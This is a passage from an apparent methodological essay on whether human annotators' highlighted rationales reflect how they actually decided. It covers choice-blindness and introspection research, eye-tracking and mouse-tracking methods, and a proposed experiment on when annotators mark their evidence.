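Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. Some participants named a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have been a reason for the original choice. A few looked at a solemn woman and praised the smile of the one they had actually picked, so some trace of the original reason had survived. In their 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 163 explanations given after undetected swaps with 228 ordinary ones,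 and again found very few differences.

An experiment with written statements comes closer to annotation. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email. The researchers then asked them to read out three of the statements and explain their ratings. By then, a glued slip of paper had come away from the page, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted".

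Participants corrected about half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They were more likely to notice when a strong opinion had been reversed, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale.

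Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe replications of choice blindness in a variety of domains. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when the experimenter has told them to look out for it.

A specific and confident rationale may therefore have nothing to do with the original decision. This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are invented. The participants may have remembered their real reasons when these fitted the photograph in front of them, and improvised only when those reasons didn't fit. Some philosophers also argue that participants change their minds when they see the swapped option, and then give honest reasons for a new choice. An annotator's judgment could also shift without any trick, if she became surer of "positive" while searching the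 review for words to support it.

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some of the choices an expert guided participants through a description of how they had chosen. With this guidance they detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 20.4% in the original protocol, by the paper's count. The paper concludes that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access to it through specific mental acts. I would be more cautious, because noticing a swap requires remembering which face one chose, and a person can remember that without knowing why she chose it. Expert interviews would also be too slow for a dataset of thousands of texts.

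### Writing for an audience

An annotator who knows her reasons may still choose among them with a reader in mind. Cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning serves largely to justify oneself and convince others. Sen, Samory and colleagues (not the group that built the Yelp dataset) apply this idea to rationales in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*. If the idea is right, annotators will tend to mark words that a stranger would accept as support and omit cues that persuaded them but would be hard to defend. In the example review, "throughout" might have convinced one annotator that the reviewer was sincere, but she would probably not mark it as evidence of praise.

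Some instructions explicitly give the annotator an audience. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators for words that would tell someone to see the film, while annotators of the Yelp reviews had to mark words that reflect the sentiment. Tan lists this as a key difference between the two sets of instructions. Crowd workers also have the researcher as an audience, because the researcher may reject their work.

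This mechanism could make annotators agree with each other more, because people who decided on different grounds may still share a sense of what sounds convincing. High agreement would then show that the marks are good justifications, but not that the annotators used the same evidence. Good justifications are an advantage for some purposes. Sen, Samory and colleagues suggest that annotators could use rationales to settle disputes over a label, which requires arguments that other people can follow.

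The difference is more worrying when an acceptable reason replaces an unacceptable one. Tan cites a 2006 study of admission decisions by Norton and colleagues, which shows that people can use legitimate information to justify preferences based on illegitimate factors such as race. Similarly, an annotator could label a social media post offensive because of its dialect, then highlight a mild swear word. The highlights would omit the dialect and include a word that wasn't the reason for the label. An auditor would have trouble detecting either error because the swear word is in the post and does support the label.

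An annotator whose marks differ from the evidence they used isn't necessarily dishonest. According to research on implicit bias that Tan cites, people are often unaware of their biases and so can't include them in an explanation. Asking annotators to be truthful would not reveal such a bias. To test for a bias about dialect, for example, researchers would have to change a post's dialect while keeping its content the same, and see whether the label changes.

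### When the text is still on screen

Marking words in a visible text is easier than explaining a past choice from memory, and it prevents some of the mistakes people make in free explanations. The annotator doesn't have to recall the wording or describe a vague impression, and she can't cite words that the review doesn't contain.

But an annotator can also find new reasons in a text she can still see. The participants in the face experiment were holding a photograph when they explained their choice, and they cited features they found in it. The participants in the moral survey had just read the altered statement aloud. Having the material in front of them didn't bring back their original reasons and may have made it easier to come up with others. Seeing the text can remind an annotator of its words, but not of which ones she had noticed before she chose the label.

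In these experiments, the photographs and statements had changed, so the original reasons often no longer applied. An annotator, however, usually sees the same text and justifies the same label, so the words that influenced her are still there and still support her choice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often she would overlook those words. They are a closer match for datasets such as e-SNLI, in which workers justified labels that other people had chosen, except that those workers knew the labels were not their own.

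Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies is closer to the task of marking a text. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full passage, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. All the students rated the passage's emotional impact. They then saw the two descriptions and judged what effect each had had or, if it had been left out of their version, would have had.

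Leaving the descriptions out of the story made no detectable difference to its rated impact, with averages less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read about the crib said that it increased the story's impact. Students who had not read the descriptions predicted much the same effects as the others reported. An annotator who highlighted the crib as a reason for calling the story moving would apparently have marked something that did not affect the judgment.

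The result is less decisive than it looks. A drowning may be so upsetting that the story has its full impact with or without the passage about the crib, even if that passage contributes when it is there. The same problem arises with a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", since either word might be enough for the label. The question may also have suggested to the students that the passage was important. The students also judged whole passages that the researchers had picked, while annotators choose which words to mark and leave most of the text unmarked.

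The type of task probably matters more than whether the text is visible. Judging sentiment in short reviews resembles judging intelligence in the job application study, because everyone knows what kind of word should count. Annotators with detailed guidelines resemble the clinicians and stockbrokers Nisbett and Wilson discuss. They could report with at least some accuracy how they weighed different indicators, perhaps because they remembered the rules they had learned. More errors are likely for offensiveness or sarcasm, where the cues are subtler and people may disagree about what should count.

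### Does being able to label imply being able to explain?

Dataset builders commonly assume that anyone who can label a text can also explain the label. Tan argues against this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If human explanations are to serve as a standard for models, they must give valid reasons for a correct label.
2. People therefore have to be able to find the correct label in the first place. For some tasks they may not be, for example when the label is how popular a tweet became.
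3. Even where people can label correctly, explaining requires a deeper understanding than predicting. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why.
4. Explaining a judgment often means reporting one's own mental processes, and such reports can be highly inaccurate.
5. Even valid explanations are incomplete, because nobody lists every step from first principles to the conclusion.

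Tan concludes that researchers should check whether human explanations are valid before treating them as the correct answer. People also readily explain wrong labels, which is another reason to doubt their explanations.

The second premise is sound but doesn't apply to most of the familiar datasets, because labels for sentiment or offensiveness are themselves human judgments. The third is convincing for written explanations but much less so for highlights. An annotator may be unable to explain how "superb" expresses praise and still be right that it made her choose "positive". Tan holds that highlighted words don't explain anything by themselves, because they don't show how the evidence leads to the label. So if an annotator doesn't fully understand how language works, that is no reason to distrust her highlights.

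For highlights, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which relies on Nisbett and Wilson and is open to the same objections as their work. The premise supports the claim that labelling does not guarantee accurate marking, since a few clear cases of inaccurate reports are enough, but it doesn't establish how often annotators mark the wrong words. The fifth premise is a problem for anyone who treats unmarked words as irrelevant, but the words marked in an incomplete rationale can still be correct.

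### What is known about annotators themselves

For people who mark texts, the best-supported finding is one-sided selection, which follows from the written instructions and can be explained without a theory of the mind. The e-SNLI rule that confined highlights for neutral pairs to the second sentence is an extreme case. People can also produce rationales for decisions they didn't make, as e-SNLI and CoS-E workers did many thousands of times, but this doesn't show that people who did make the decision would have marked different words.

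Annotators' written explanations can also be poor. In one e-SNLI pair that Tan reproduces, the premise is that spectators are watching several bikers on a stone road, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained the label by arguing that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the hypothesis. However, the error is in the written explanation, and the words the worker highlighted may still have been sensible.

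The other mechanisms are inferred from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson's participants judged stockings, stories and job applicants, and participants in the choice-blindness experiments explained their choices aloud, but none of them highlighted words to support a label. Norton and colleagues studied admissions decisions, and Sen, Samory and colleagues applied Mercier and Sperber's theory to annotation without testing it. This work gives good reason to expect errors in post-decision rationales, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in any dataset.

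The trick from the moral survey could be adapted to annotation. A form could occasionally show an annotator the opposite of the label she chose and ask her to highlight the words that support it. If she did so without noticing the switch, her marks could not be a record of why she chose her label. This would work best with mixed reviews, because a review that contains only praise has nothing to mark for "negative", and she would soon notice the switch.

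## Recording evidence while the annotator decides

Secretly switching an annotator's label could reveal that her marks don't record how she decided, but not which words guided her. To learn that, researchers need to make a process record before she commits to a label. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Method | What it records | Precision | Main cost | Effect on the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
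| Laboratory eye tracking | Where her eyes rest, and for how long | Single words | Equipment and an hour or more per person | Small, since she reads a normal text |
| Webcam eye tracking | A rough estimate of the same | Lines or passages | Low pay per person, but heavy data loss | She has to keep her head still |
| Uncovering text with a mouse | Which words she uncovers, and for how long | A word and its close neighbours | Low, since it runs in a browser | Slower reading |
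| Marking during first reading | Words she highlights, with times | Single words | Very low | She has to judge words while still deciding |
| Thinking aloud | What she says | Only what she mentions | Recording and transcription | Slower work, and changed performance if she has to explain herself |

Laboratory eye tracking is the most developed of these methods. Webcam and mouse-tracking studies convert their raw signal into a score for each word in much the same way.

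### Laboratory eye tracking

People's eyes don't glide along a line of text. They rest on one spot, usually for 200 to 250 milliseconds, and then jump ahead by about seven to nine letters. Each rest is a fixation, and readers take in useful visual information only during fixations. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner’s guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, explain how researchers process recordings of these movements. For an annotation study, the steps are roughly as follows:

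1. Calibrate the tracker. It shines infrared light at the eye and films the reflections while the annotator looks at dots in known positions. A second set of dots shows how far its estimates are off. The error should be smaller than the width of a letter, because only one blank space separates neighbouring words.
2. Group the recorded positions into fixations. A good tracker records 1,000 positions per second.
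3. Remove fixations that are too short or too long to reflect reading. The most common lower limit is 80 milliseconds, and many researchers set an upper limit between 800 and 1,200. These limits are largely a matter of convention, but in one comparison the choice between them did not change which results were statistically significant.
4. Assign each fixation to a word. If the eyes land on a blank space, the fixation usually counts towards the next word. Trackers are less precise vertically, so texts of several lines need wide spacing.
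5. Add up the fixations on each word to get its dwell time.

Dwell time includes re-reading. If an annotator looks at "thin" for 220 milliseconds, moves on, and later returns to it for 180, the word's dwell time is 400 milliseconds and its first-pass time is 220. Keeping both figures is useful because she may have returned to the word after making up her mind.

Slow readers have longer dwell times on every word. To make readers comparable, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, divided each reader's dwell time on a word by that reader's total for the passage, then averaged the shares over all readers. With $T_{r,w}$ for the dwell time of reader $r$ on word $w$, and $N$ readers, the score of the word is

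$$s_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{T_{r,w}}{\sum_{v}T_{r,v}} .$$

Suppose an annotator fixates for a total of 1,500 milliseconds while reading "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", with 310 on "superb", 300 on "throughout" and 260 on "thin". These words' shares of the total fixation time are 0.21, 0.20 and 0.17. An annotator who fixated on every word for twice as long would have the same shares.

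Readers skip about 30% of words, and researchers can record a skipped word as zero or as missing. Suppose three out of ten annotators look at "but" for 240 milliseconds each and the others skip it. The average is 72 milliseconds if the skips count as zeros and 240 if they count as missing. Schotter and Dillon treat this as a theoretical choice as well as a statistical one. Zeros make more sense for scoring how much attention a word received, because otherwise a single reader could push a word that nearly everyone ignored to the top of the ranking. But zeros give the data a distribution that violates the assumptions of many statistical tests, so it helps to report the skipping rate separately.

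The main drawback is the laboratory time required. Malmaud and colleagues recorded 269 people for an hour to an hour and a half each, or roughly 270 to 400 hours in total, for 30 newspaper articles.

Recording should interfere little with the decision, because the annotator only has to read a normal text and choose a label. The task she expects afterwards may matter more. Schotter and Dillon report that difficult comprehension questions can change how much people re-read, so an annotator who knows she will have to justify her label may also read differently.

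### Webcam eye tracking

Webcams can collect gaze data from people at home. For *WebQAmGaze*, Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) recorded 600 people reading short texts in four languages, nearly all of them on their own computers. Paid participants received $7 and a bonus of up to $2, and sessions averaged about 18 minutes.

Only 353 of the 600 recordings were usable. Most of the excluded participants had answered fewer than half of the questions about the texts correctly, a general problem with online studies. Others had cameras that recorded fewer than ten positions per second or software that failed to store the data.

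The remaining recordings were too imprecise to show which word a person was looking at. The average error was between 76 and 138 pixels, depending on the screen. In the texts, the word "in" was 48 pixels wide, "competitive" was 150, and every word was 40 pixels high. An error of 100 pixels can therefore move a fixation to a neighbouring word or another line.

Webcam data match laboratory data better when averaged over many readers. Some of the texts came from an older laboratory dataset, so Ribeiro and colleagues could compare how webcam and laboratory readers distributed their time over the words. The correlation was 0.58 to 0.64 for the four English texts. It reached 0.76 for a Turkish text with 117 webcam readers, but was only 0.35 for one with four. Removing people with poor calibration did not improve the correlations. Part of the agreement probably arises because everyone spends longer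 on long words.

Since most datasets have only a few annotators per text, webcams are better suited to showing which passage of a long text people consulted than which words they looked at in a sentence. For this purpose, a study could use large type and wide gaps between the passages.

### Uncovering text with a mouse

Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR) blurs the whole text except for a small area around the mouse pointer. Participants move the mouse to read, and the computer records the pointer's position. They can skip words and go back, unlike in self-paced reading, an older method in which participants press a key to see each new word. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues introduced MoTR in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024).

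Wilcox and colleagues tested MoTR on English texts for which eye-tracking data already existed. MoTR reading times correlated well with the eye-tracking data, and better than self-paced reading times did. Participants sometimes stopped at individual words, as the eyes do, and sometimes moved steadily across the line, slowing down at difficult points.

If the clear area is too large, it shows several words at once and researchers can't tell which one the person is reading, but if it is too small, moving the mouse becomes tiring. In *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, Popescu and Nisioi (2025) used an area of 102 pixels with a gradual blur at the edge. They recorded the pointer's position 20 times per second and spaced the lines 55 pixels apart to make participants less likely to slip onto the wrong line.

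MoTR is cheap because it runs in a browser. Participants in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) received £3.75 for a median reading time of 25 minutes, and DiLi Lab has published code and trial data that others can adapt. The main disadvantage is that people read more slowly with MoTR. Popescu and Nisioi's five readers averaged 436 to 604 milliseconds per word, compared with laboratory averages of 210 to 403 milliseconds that Ribeiro and colleagues quote for other texts and languages.

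The blur also helps a process record because people using MoTR can't read a word they haven't uncovered, whereas in normal reading they can take in a word from the corner of the eye. If the annotator never moved the pointer near "thin", the word could have influenced her only through a guess. Researchers can conclude this only if they keep the raw data, since cleaning usually removes words that participants uncovered very briefly.

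### Marking during first reading

Asking annotators to highlight words as they read requires no special equipment and shows exactly which words they meant. For the highlights to be a useful record of the process, the form has to save the time of every highlight and deletion, and lock the highlights once the annotator chooses a label. A word's score can then be the share of annotators who had it highlighted when they chose a label. If some annotators highlight far more than others, one can divide each annotator's marks by that annotator's total, as with dwell times.

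An unmarked word is hard to interpret. The annotator may not have reached it yet, may have read it and considered it irrelevant, or may have used it without thinking it worth marking. The instructions should ask for evidence on both sides, as they should when annotators mark words after a decision.

Highlighting is also more likely than eye tracking to change the decision, because the annotator has to judge how much each word matters while she is deciding. She may read more carefully than usual, or feel committed to a label after highlighting two words that favour it. Researchers would have to compare her labels with those of annotators who only read and choose to measure these effects. The closest existing evidence comes from research on thinking aloud.

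### Thinking aloud

Someone who thinks aloud says whatever goes through her mind while she works. Researchers record her, make a timestamped transcript, and note which words of the text she mentions before she announces her decision. "Thin plot... but superb acting, so positive" counts as one mention each of "thin", "plot", "but", "superb" and "acting". A remark such as "sounds enthusiastic" is harder to convert into scores because it doesn't refer to any particular word. Ideally, two people match such remarks to the text independently, and the researchers report how often the two agree.

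Ericsson and Simon predicted that saying what they are already thinking would not affect how well people perform a task, but that having to explain themselves would change their thinking. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while performing a task with people who performed it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03), but participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than the silent group. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

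The instructions therefore matter a lot. "Say out loud whatever you are thinking" is fairly unlikely to change how the annotator works, but "tell us why you are choosing this label" is likely to. Highlighting evidence is probably closer to the second instruction, because it requires her to select words for their relevance.

However, the meta-analysis measured performance, and many annotation tasks have no correct answer. If thinking aloud made some annotators stricter about offensive language and others more lenient, accuracy might not change even though individual labels did. An annotation study would need to compare the labels from annotators who think aloud with those from a silent group.

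### Why looking at a word is not the same as using it

People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict from the context, whatever they are trying to find out. Schotter and Dillon note that researchers call these three properties "the big three" and usually control for them. In Popescu and Nisioi's mouse-tracking data, the three properties together explained about 40% of the variation in reading times.

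Dwell time can also be recorded on a word that didn't cause it. A rare word may slow reading of the next word, and readers tend to pause at the end of a clause or sentence. In the example review, "throughout" is long and comes last, so an annotator would probably spend a good deal of time on it even if it had no effect on her label.

People can use a word without looking directly at it, because they partly process the next word while their eyes are still on the current one. They skip short, common and predictable words most often. Readers skip "the" about half the time, which hardly matters for a sentiment label, but "not" is also short and common, and it can reverse the meaning of a review.

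Dwell times may reveal little about a judgment, as Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) show in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* They used ZuCo's recordings of 12 people reading film review sentences to judge their sentiment. Two of the best predictors of where people looked had nothing to do with sentiment. They were the rarity of each word in English and E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements in ordinary reading.

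They then gave a trained sentiment classifier the words of each sentence one at a time, starting with the ones people had looked at longest. This order was no better at getting the classifier to the correct label than the order E-Z Reader predicted, so the words people looked at longest were not especially useful to the classifier. People may rely on different words than a classifier does, so the test doesn't prove that the readers ignored the words they looked at. But it gives no reason to treat the longest-viewed words as the evidence for their judgments.

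Annotators may keep reading after they have decided, although some tasks discourage this. In *ZuCo 2.0* (2019), participants read some sentences normally and others to check for a particular relation, such as whether someone had received an award. In one example, fixations continue to the end of the sentence during normal reading but stop after the decisive words during the relation check.

### How much the task changes reading

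Gaze depends heavily on the words themselves, but it also changes with the reader's goal. Malmaud and colleagues showed this with newspaper paragraphs and multiple-choice questions. They had identified the passage needed to answer each question. Participants saw the question before the paragraph in half of the conditions, and only afterwards in the other half.

Participants who knew the question before reading spent much longer per word on the relevant passage than on the rest of the paragraph. Those who didn't know it spent slightly less time per word on that passage than elsewhere. Since both groups read the same words, word length and frequency can't explain the difference. Knowing the question also made people read faster overall and answer more accurately (86.9% compared with 81.9%).

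These dwell times contained useful information beyond the location of the relevant passage. A language model trained to predict them while learning to answer questions did better than one trained on the hand-marked passages and one trained on the gaze of people who had not seen the question.

Webcam gaze data show a similar effect. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants spent slightly more time on words in the relevant passage when they were searching for an answer than when they were reading normally. Measures of their gaze helped to predict whether they would answer correctly when they were searching, but were little better than chance in normal reading.

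The evidence from ZuCo is weaker. It includes 48 sentences that participants read both normally and while looking for a relation, and Brandl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the dwell times in the two conditions. The two kinds of reading were clearly similar, but it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference came from the task, because gaze is noisy and even two normal readings of the same sentence would not match perfectly. An earlier paper, *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021), describes a neural network that used both gaze and brain activity to tell the two kinds of reading apart in ZuCo 2.0. It was right 69.79% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

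Process records are likely to be more informative for tasks with localised evidence, such as checking a claim against a long document, than for rating a short review. People answering a question can usually focus on one passage and ignore the rest, so the task visibly affects how they read. The sentiment of a review can depend on every sentence, so an annotator judging it may read much as she would for pleasure.

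### Separating the decision from ordinary reading

The most direct way to remove the influence of the words themselves is to have other people read the same texts without the annotation task. If $s_w$ is a word's average share of dwell time, the effect of the task is

$$d_w = s_w^{\text{task}} - s_w^{\text{ordinary}} .$$

Suppose "superb" has a share of 0.21 among annotators and 0.15 among ordinary readers, while "throughout" has a share of 0.20 in both groups. Subtracting the readers' share from the annotators' gives "superb" a score of 0.06 and "throughout" a score of 0. The annotators' shares alone would have made the two words look almost equally important.

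Shares add up to one, so the differences add up to zero. If annotators spend more time on "superb", other words lose share even if annotators look at them for just as long. A negative score doesn't mean that annotators avoided a word, so it helps to report dwell times in milliseconds too.

The comparison group should have a definite task, such as reading to answer simple comprehension questions. According to Schotter and Dillon, people who are barely paying attention show weaker effects of word frequency, while proofreaders show stronger ones. An inattentive comparison group would therefore leave some of the influence of word frequency in the scores. If the same people have to do both tasks, Schotter and Dillon suggest keeping the tasks in separate blocks and considering whether the more natural one should come first, since people may keep following the earlier instructions. Each task would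 need different texts, because people read a review differently the second time.

Where no comparison group is available, a regression can estimate how long people would normally spend on each word:

$$T_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{length}_w + \beta_2\,\text{frequency}_w + \beta_3\,\text{surprisal}_w + \varepsilon_w .$$

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. A word's score is the remainder $\varepsilon_w$, the time that these properties don't explain. Popescu and Nisioi estimated that each additional letter added 57 milliseconds and each bit of surprisal added 16 milliseconds. If the same figures applied to English, the four extra letters in "throughout" would give it 229 milliseconds more than "superb", for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

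The time that regression leaves unexplained includes random noise and personal habits as well as any effect of the task. Regression can also remove real evidence, because the words that decide a label are often unexpected. An annotator may spend longer on "superb" both because it is surprising and because it decides the label, and the regression would attribute part of that time to surprisal. A comparison group of ordinary readers avoids this problem because they are just as surprised by the word.

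Neither correction deals with reading after the decision. To detect it, researchers need the time of every fixation or mouse movement, so that they can score words separately for the first pass, re-reading, and the last second or two before the click. If a word scores highly only in the last interval, the annotator may have been checking a choice she had already made. Letting annotators respond as soon as they know the answer also helps. In their search task, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to press the space bar once they had found what they were looking for.

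### Mouse tracking during preference judgments

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse tracking in a real annotation task. Their 300 participants read a prompt written for an AI assistant and two responses, then chose the more helpful one. Developers use such judgments to train language models. The prompt and responses together averaged 356 words, far more than the one or two sentences typical of earlier mouse-tracking studies. Three people judged each of the 1,000 items, and each participant received $3 for completing a tutorial and ten judgments.

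The researchers removed visits to a word that lasted less than 160 or more than 4,000 milliseconds, then added up the durations of the rest. They converted the totals into z-scores, which give the distance from the average in standard deviations. They then scored each word from 1 for a very short time to 5 for a very long one, or 0 if the participant had skipped it. The final score was the average across participants.

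To study the order of reading, the researchers divided each item into the prompt and the two responses. They counted a part as re-read if the participant left it and later returned, ignoring visits of less than a second. Participants re-read at least one part in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of cases, the rejected response in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. They therefore revisited the prompt about as often as the rejected response, although the abstract says they rarely revisited the prompt. Among participants who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last.

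Many people decided without reading everything. They skipped more words in the rejected response than in the chosen one (21.7 vs. 15.6 on average), although chosen responses were slightly longer. The skipped words were mostly near the end, which suggests that people often stopped reading partway through. A rationale that cited the last sentence of a rejected response might therefore refer to text the annotator never read.

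Reading behaviour was also related to whether annotators agreed:

| Behaviour | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the responses | Less common | More common |
| Moves between parts of the item | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on (IoU) | 0.16 | 0.13 |

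The first four differences were statistically significant. The difference in the share of words read was not significant, and the difference in overlap fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as a sign of careful review and back-and-forth reading as a sign of indecision. But the differences are small and correlational, and a hard item could cause both the back-and-forth reading and the disagreement. The tests also treated pairs of annotators as independent, although each person contributed ten judgments.

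Even when two annotators preferred the same response, only about 16% of the words that either had focused on were common to both. One annotator's record is therefore a poor guide to where another will look, and a model's explanation could score badly against it just because annotators focus on different words.

Participants tolerated the blurred text fairly well. Of the 68 people who answered a survey after the pilot study, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking, eight positively, seven negatively and five neutrally. The main complaint was that it slowed them down. Participants' choices matched those in the original dataset 59% of the time, compared with 63% agreement in a check reported by the dataset's builders. The similar rates are reassuring but don't rule out that blurring affected the decisions, because no group judged the same items with the text unblurred.

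The study also had no group that read the items without choosing, so its word scores mix evidence for the decision with the effects of word length and rarity. People also tended to return to the response they chose, and De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming their choice before submitting it. If so, the extra time they spent on that response was a result of the decision, even though it came before the click. Scores based only on the first reading of each response would avoid most of this problem, and they can be calculated from the recorded mouse movements.

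## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of timing

Some of ZuCo's film review sentences have both eye-tracking data from readers and words that annotators later marked for Jakobsen and colleagues. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of timing. The eye tracker recorded looking while the survey recorded clicking, the readers and the annotators were different people, and only the annotators had instructions about what to mark. Any of these differences could explain why the two sets of words differ.

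To isolate the effect of timing, researchers need groups of annotators who differ only in when they mark their rationales. No published experiment on text seems to do this, although one may exist outside the computer science literature.

### The closest existing experiments

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) came close to isolating the effect of timing in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. Participants saw a blurred photograph and a question about it, such as how many players were visible, and rubbed parts of the picture with the mouse to sharpen them. In one version, they were not shown the answer and had to enter one. In another, they saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. A third version also showed them the original photograph.

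Other people then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. Their accuracy was 75.2% when the person who sharpened the picture had not known the answer, 78.7% when that person had known it, and 71.2% when that person had also seen the original photograph. Accuracy with the original photograph was 80.0%.

Participants who did not know the answer often stopped sharpening the image too early. Someone counting players might sharpen two, miss a third and answer "two". Das and colleagues call such a record incomplete. It is a poor justification of the correct answer, but a good record of why that person answered "two". Showing participants the correct answer produced better evidence for that answer but removed the information needed to study how people decide.

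The experiment doesn't isolate timing because participants who knew the answer also received different instructions. Only they had to think about another viewer and keep the sharpened area small.

The closest study of text is *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which compared kinds of annotation by how much they improve a classifier for the time they take. Crowd workers chose labels for film review sentences, marked words to support labels they were given, or chose labels and marked words to support them. Chance-corrected agreement on the labels was 0.74 when workers only chose labels and 0.70 when they also marked words. The overlap between workers' marks was 0.78 when the labels were supplied and 0.66 when workers chose their own.

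Workers may have marked more personal reasons when they had chosen the label themselves. But people who choose different labels tend to mark different words, which would also lower the overlap. Comparing only workers who chose the same label would help separate these explanations. The study varied who chose the label and whether workers marked words, but not when they marked them.

At least one study collected marks before labels. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), three annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, marked words in each piece, and then chose a label for the claim. All three followed this order, so there is no group that labeled first to compare them with. They also read everything before marking anything, so they could have chosen a label by then.

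### Five groups of annotators

A study that isolates timing could use short film reviews and assign annotators at random to five groups:

| Group | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Own label, early marks | Read the review and mark words along the way, then choose a label |
| Own label, late marks | Read the review, choose a label, then mark words |
| Supplied label, early marks | See the label, then read the review and mark words along the way |
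| Supplied label, late marks | See the label, read the review, then go back and mark words |
| Label only | Read the review and choose a label |

The four groups that mark words use the same highlighting tool and instructions, and they all know from the start that they will have to mark words. If only the early markers knew, the groups would differ in how they read as well as in when they marked.

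The form can show early markers one sentence of the review at a time and ask them to mark it before they open the next, so that their marks can't depend on sentences they haven't read. The other groups also have to read one sentence at a time to keep the reading task the same. Even then, marks in the opening sentences are more likely to predate an annotator's decision than marks near the end.

Annotators who mark a review after choosing its label have also read the whole review, and either the choice or the reading could change what they mark. The groups with supplied labels help separate these effects. Their annotators don't choose a label, so a difference between early and late marks in those groups should come mostly from having already read the review.

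Suppose that among annotators who choose their own label, 40% of early markers mark "thin" but only 15% of late markers do. With supplied labels, the figures are 20% and 14%. The part of the difference that goes with making a decision is then

$$(0.40 - 0.15) - (0.20 - 0.14) = 0.19 .$$

This may be an underestimate, because people who receive a label can still privately judge the review.

The supplied labels should come from the study. Each annotator in a supplied-label group can receive the labels picked by one randomly chosen annotator in the matching own-label group, so that both groups justify the same mix of labels, including unusual ones. The form should ask annotators whether they agree with the supplied label only after they have finished marking, since asking earlier would make them decide on a label themselves.

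The experiment also has to lock each answer before showing the next step. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-ToM* when they checked reasons that a language model had written for answers to questions about characters in stories. Three of the researchers answered each question from the story alone and recorded their evidence before they saw the reasons. They recorded any later revisions separately, so the original answers could not be overwritten. They also could not see the reference answers or the predictions of the models under test.

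A timing study could use the same system of separate records as Chung and colleagues, although they were not studying timing. For example, if late markers may change their label while marking, the researchers need a record of the label each marker chose first.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

Small changes in the instructions can greatly change what people mark. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave crowd workers 100 film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, each with its correct sentiment label, and asked them to mark the important words, varying only the instructions.

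In four versions of the instructions, workers had to mark "words" or "parts" of the sentence that either supported the sentiment or were critical for predicting it. Two more versions added examples, with either single words or long phrases marked. In the last version, workers had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment.

Chiang and Lee then compared the marks with the explanations that five attribution methods produced for a classifier. The table shows two of these methods, integrated gradients and one that uses only the size of the gradient.

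| Instructions | Share of words marked | Agreement with integrated gradients | Agreement with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Words critical for predicting | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Parts that support | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Removing the word lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Examples with single words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
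| Examples with long phrases | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

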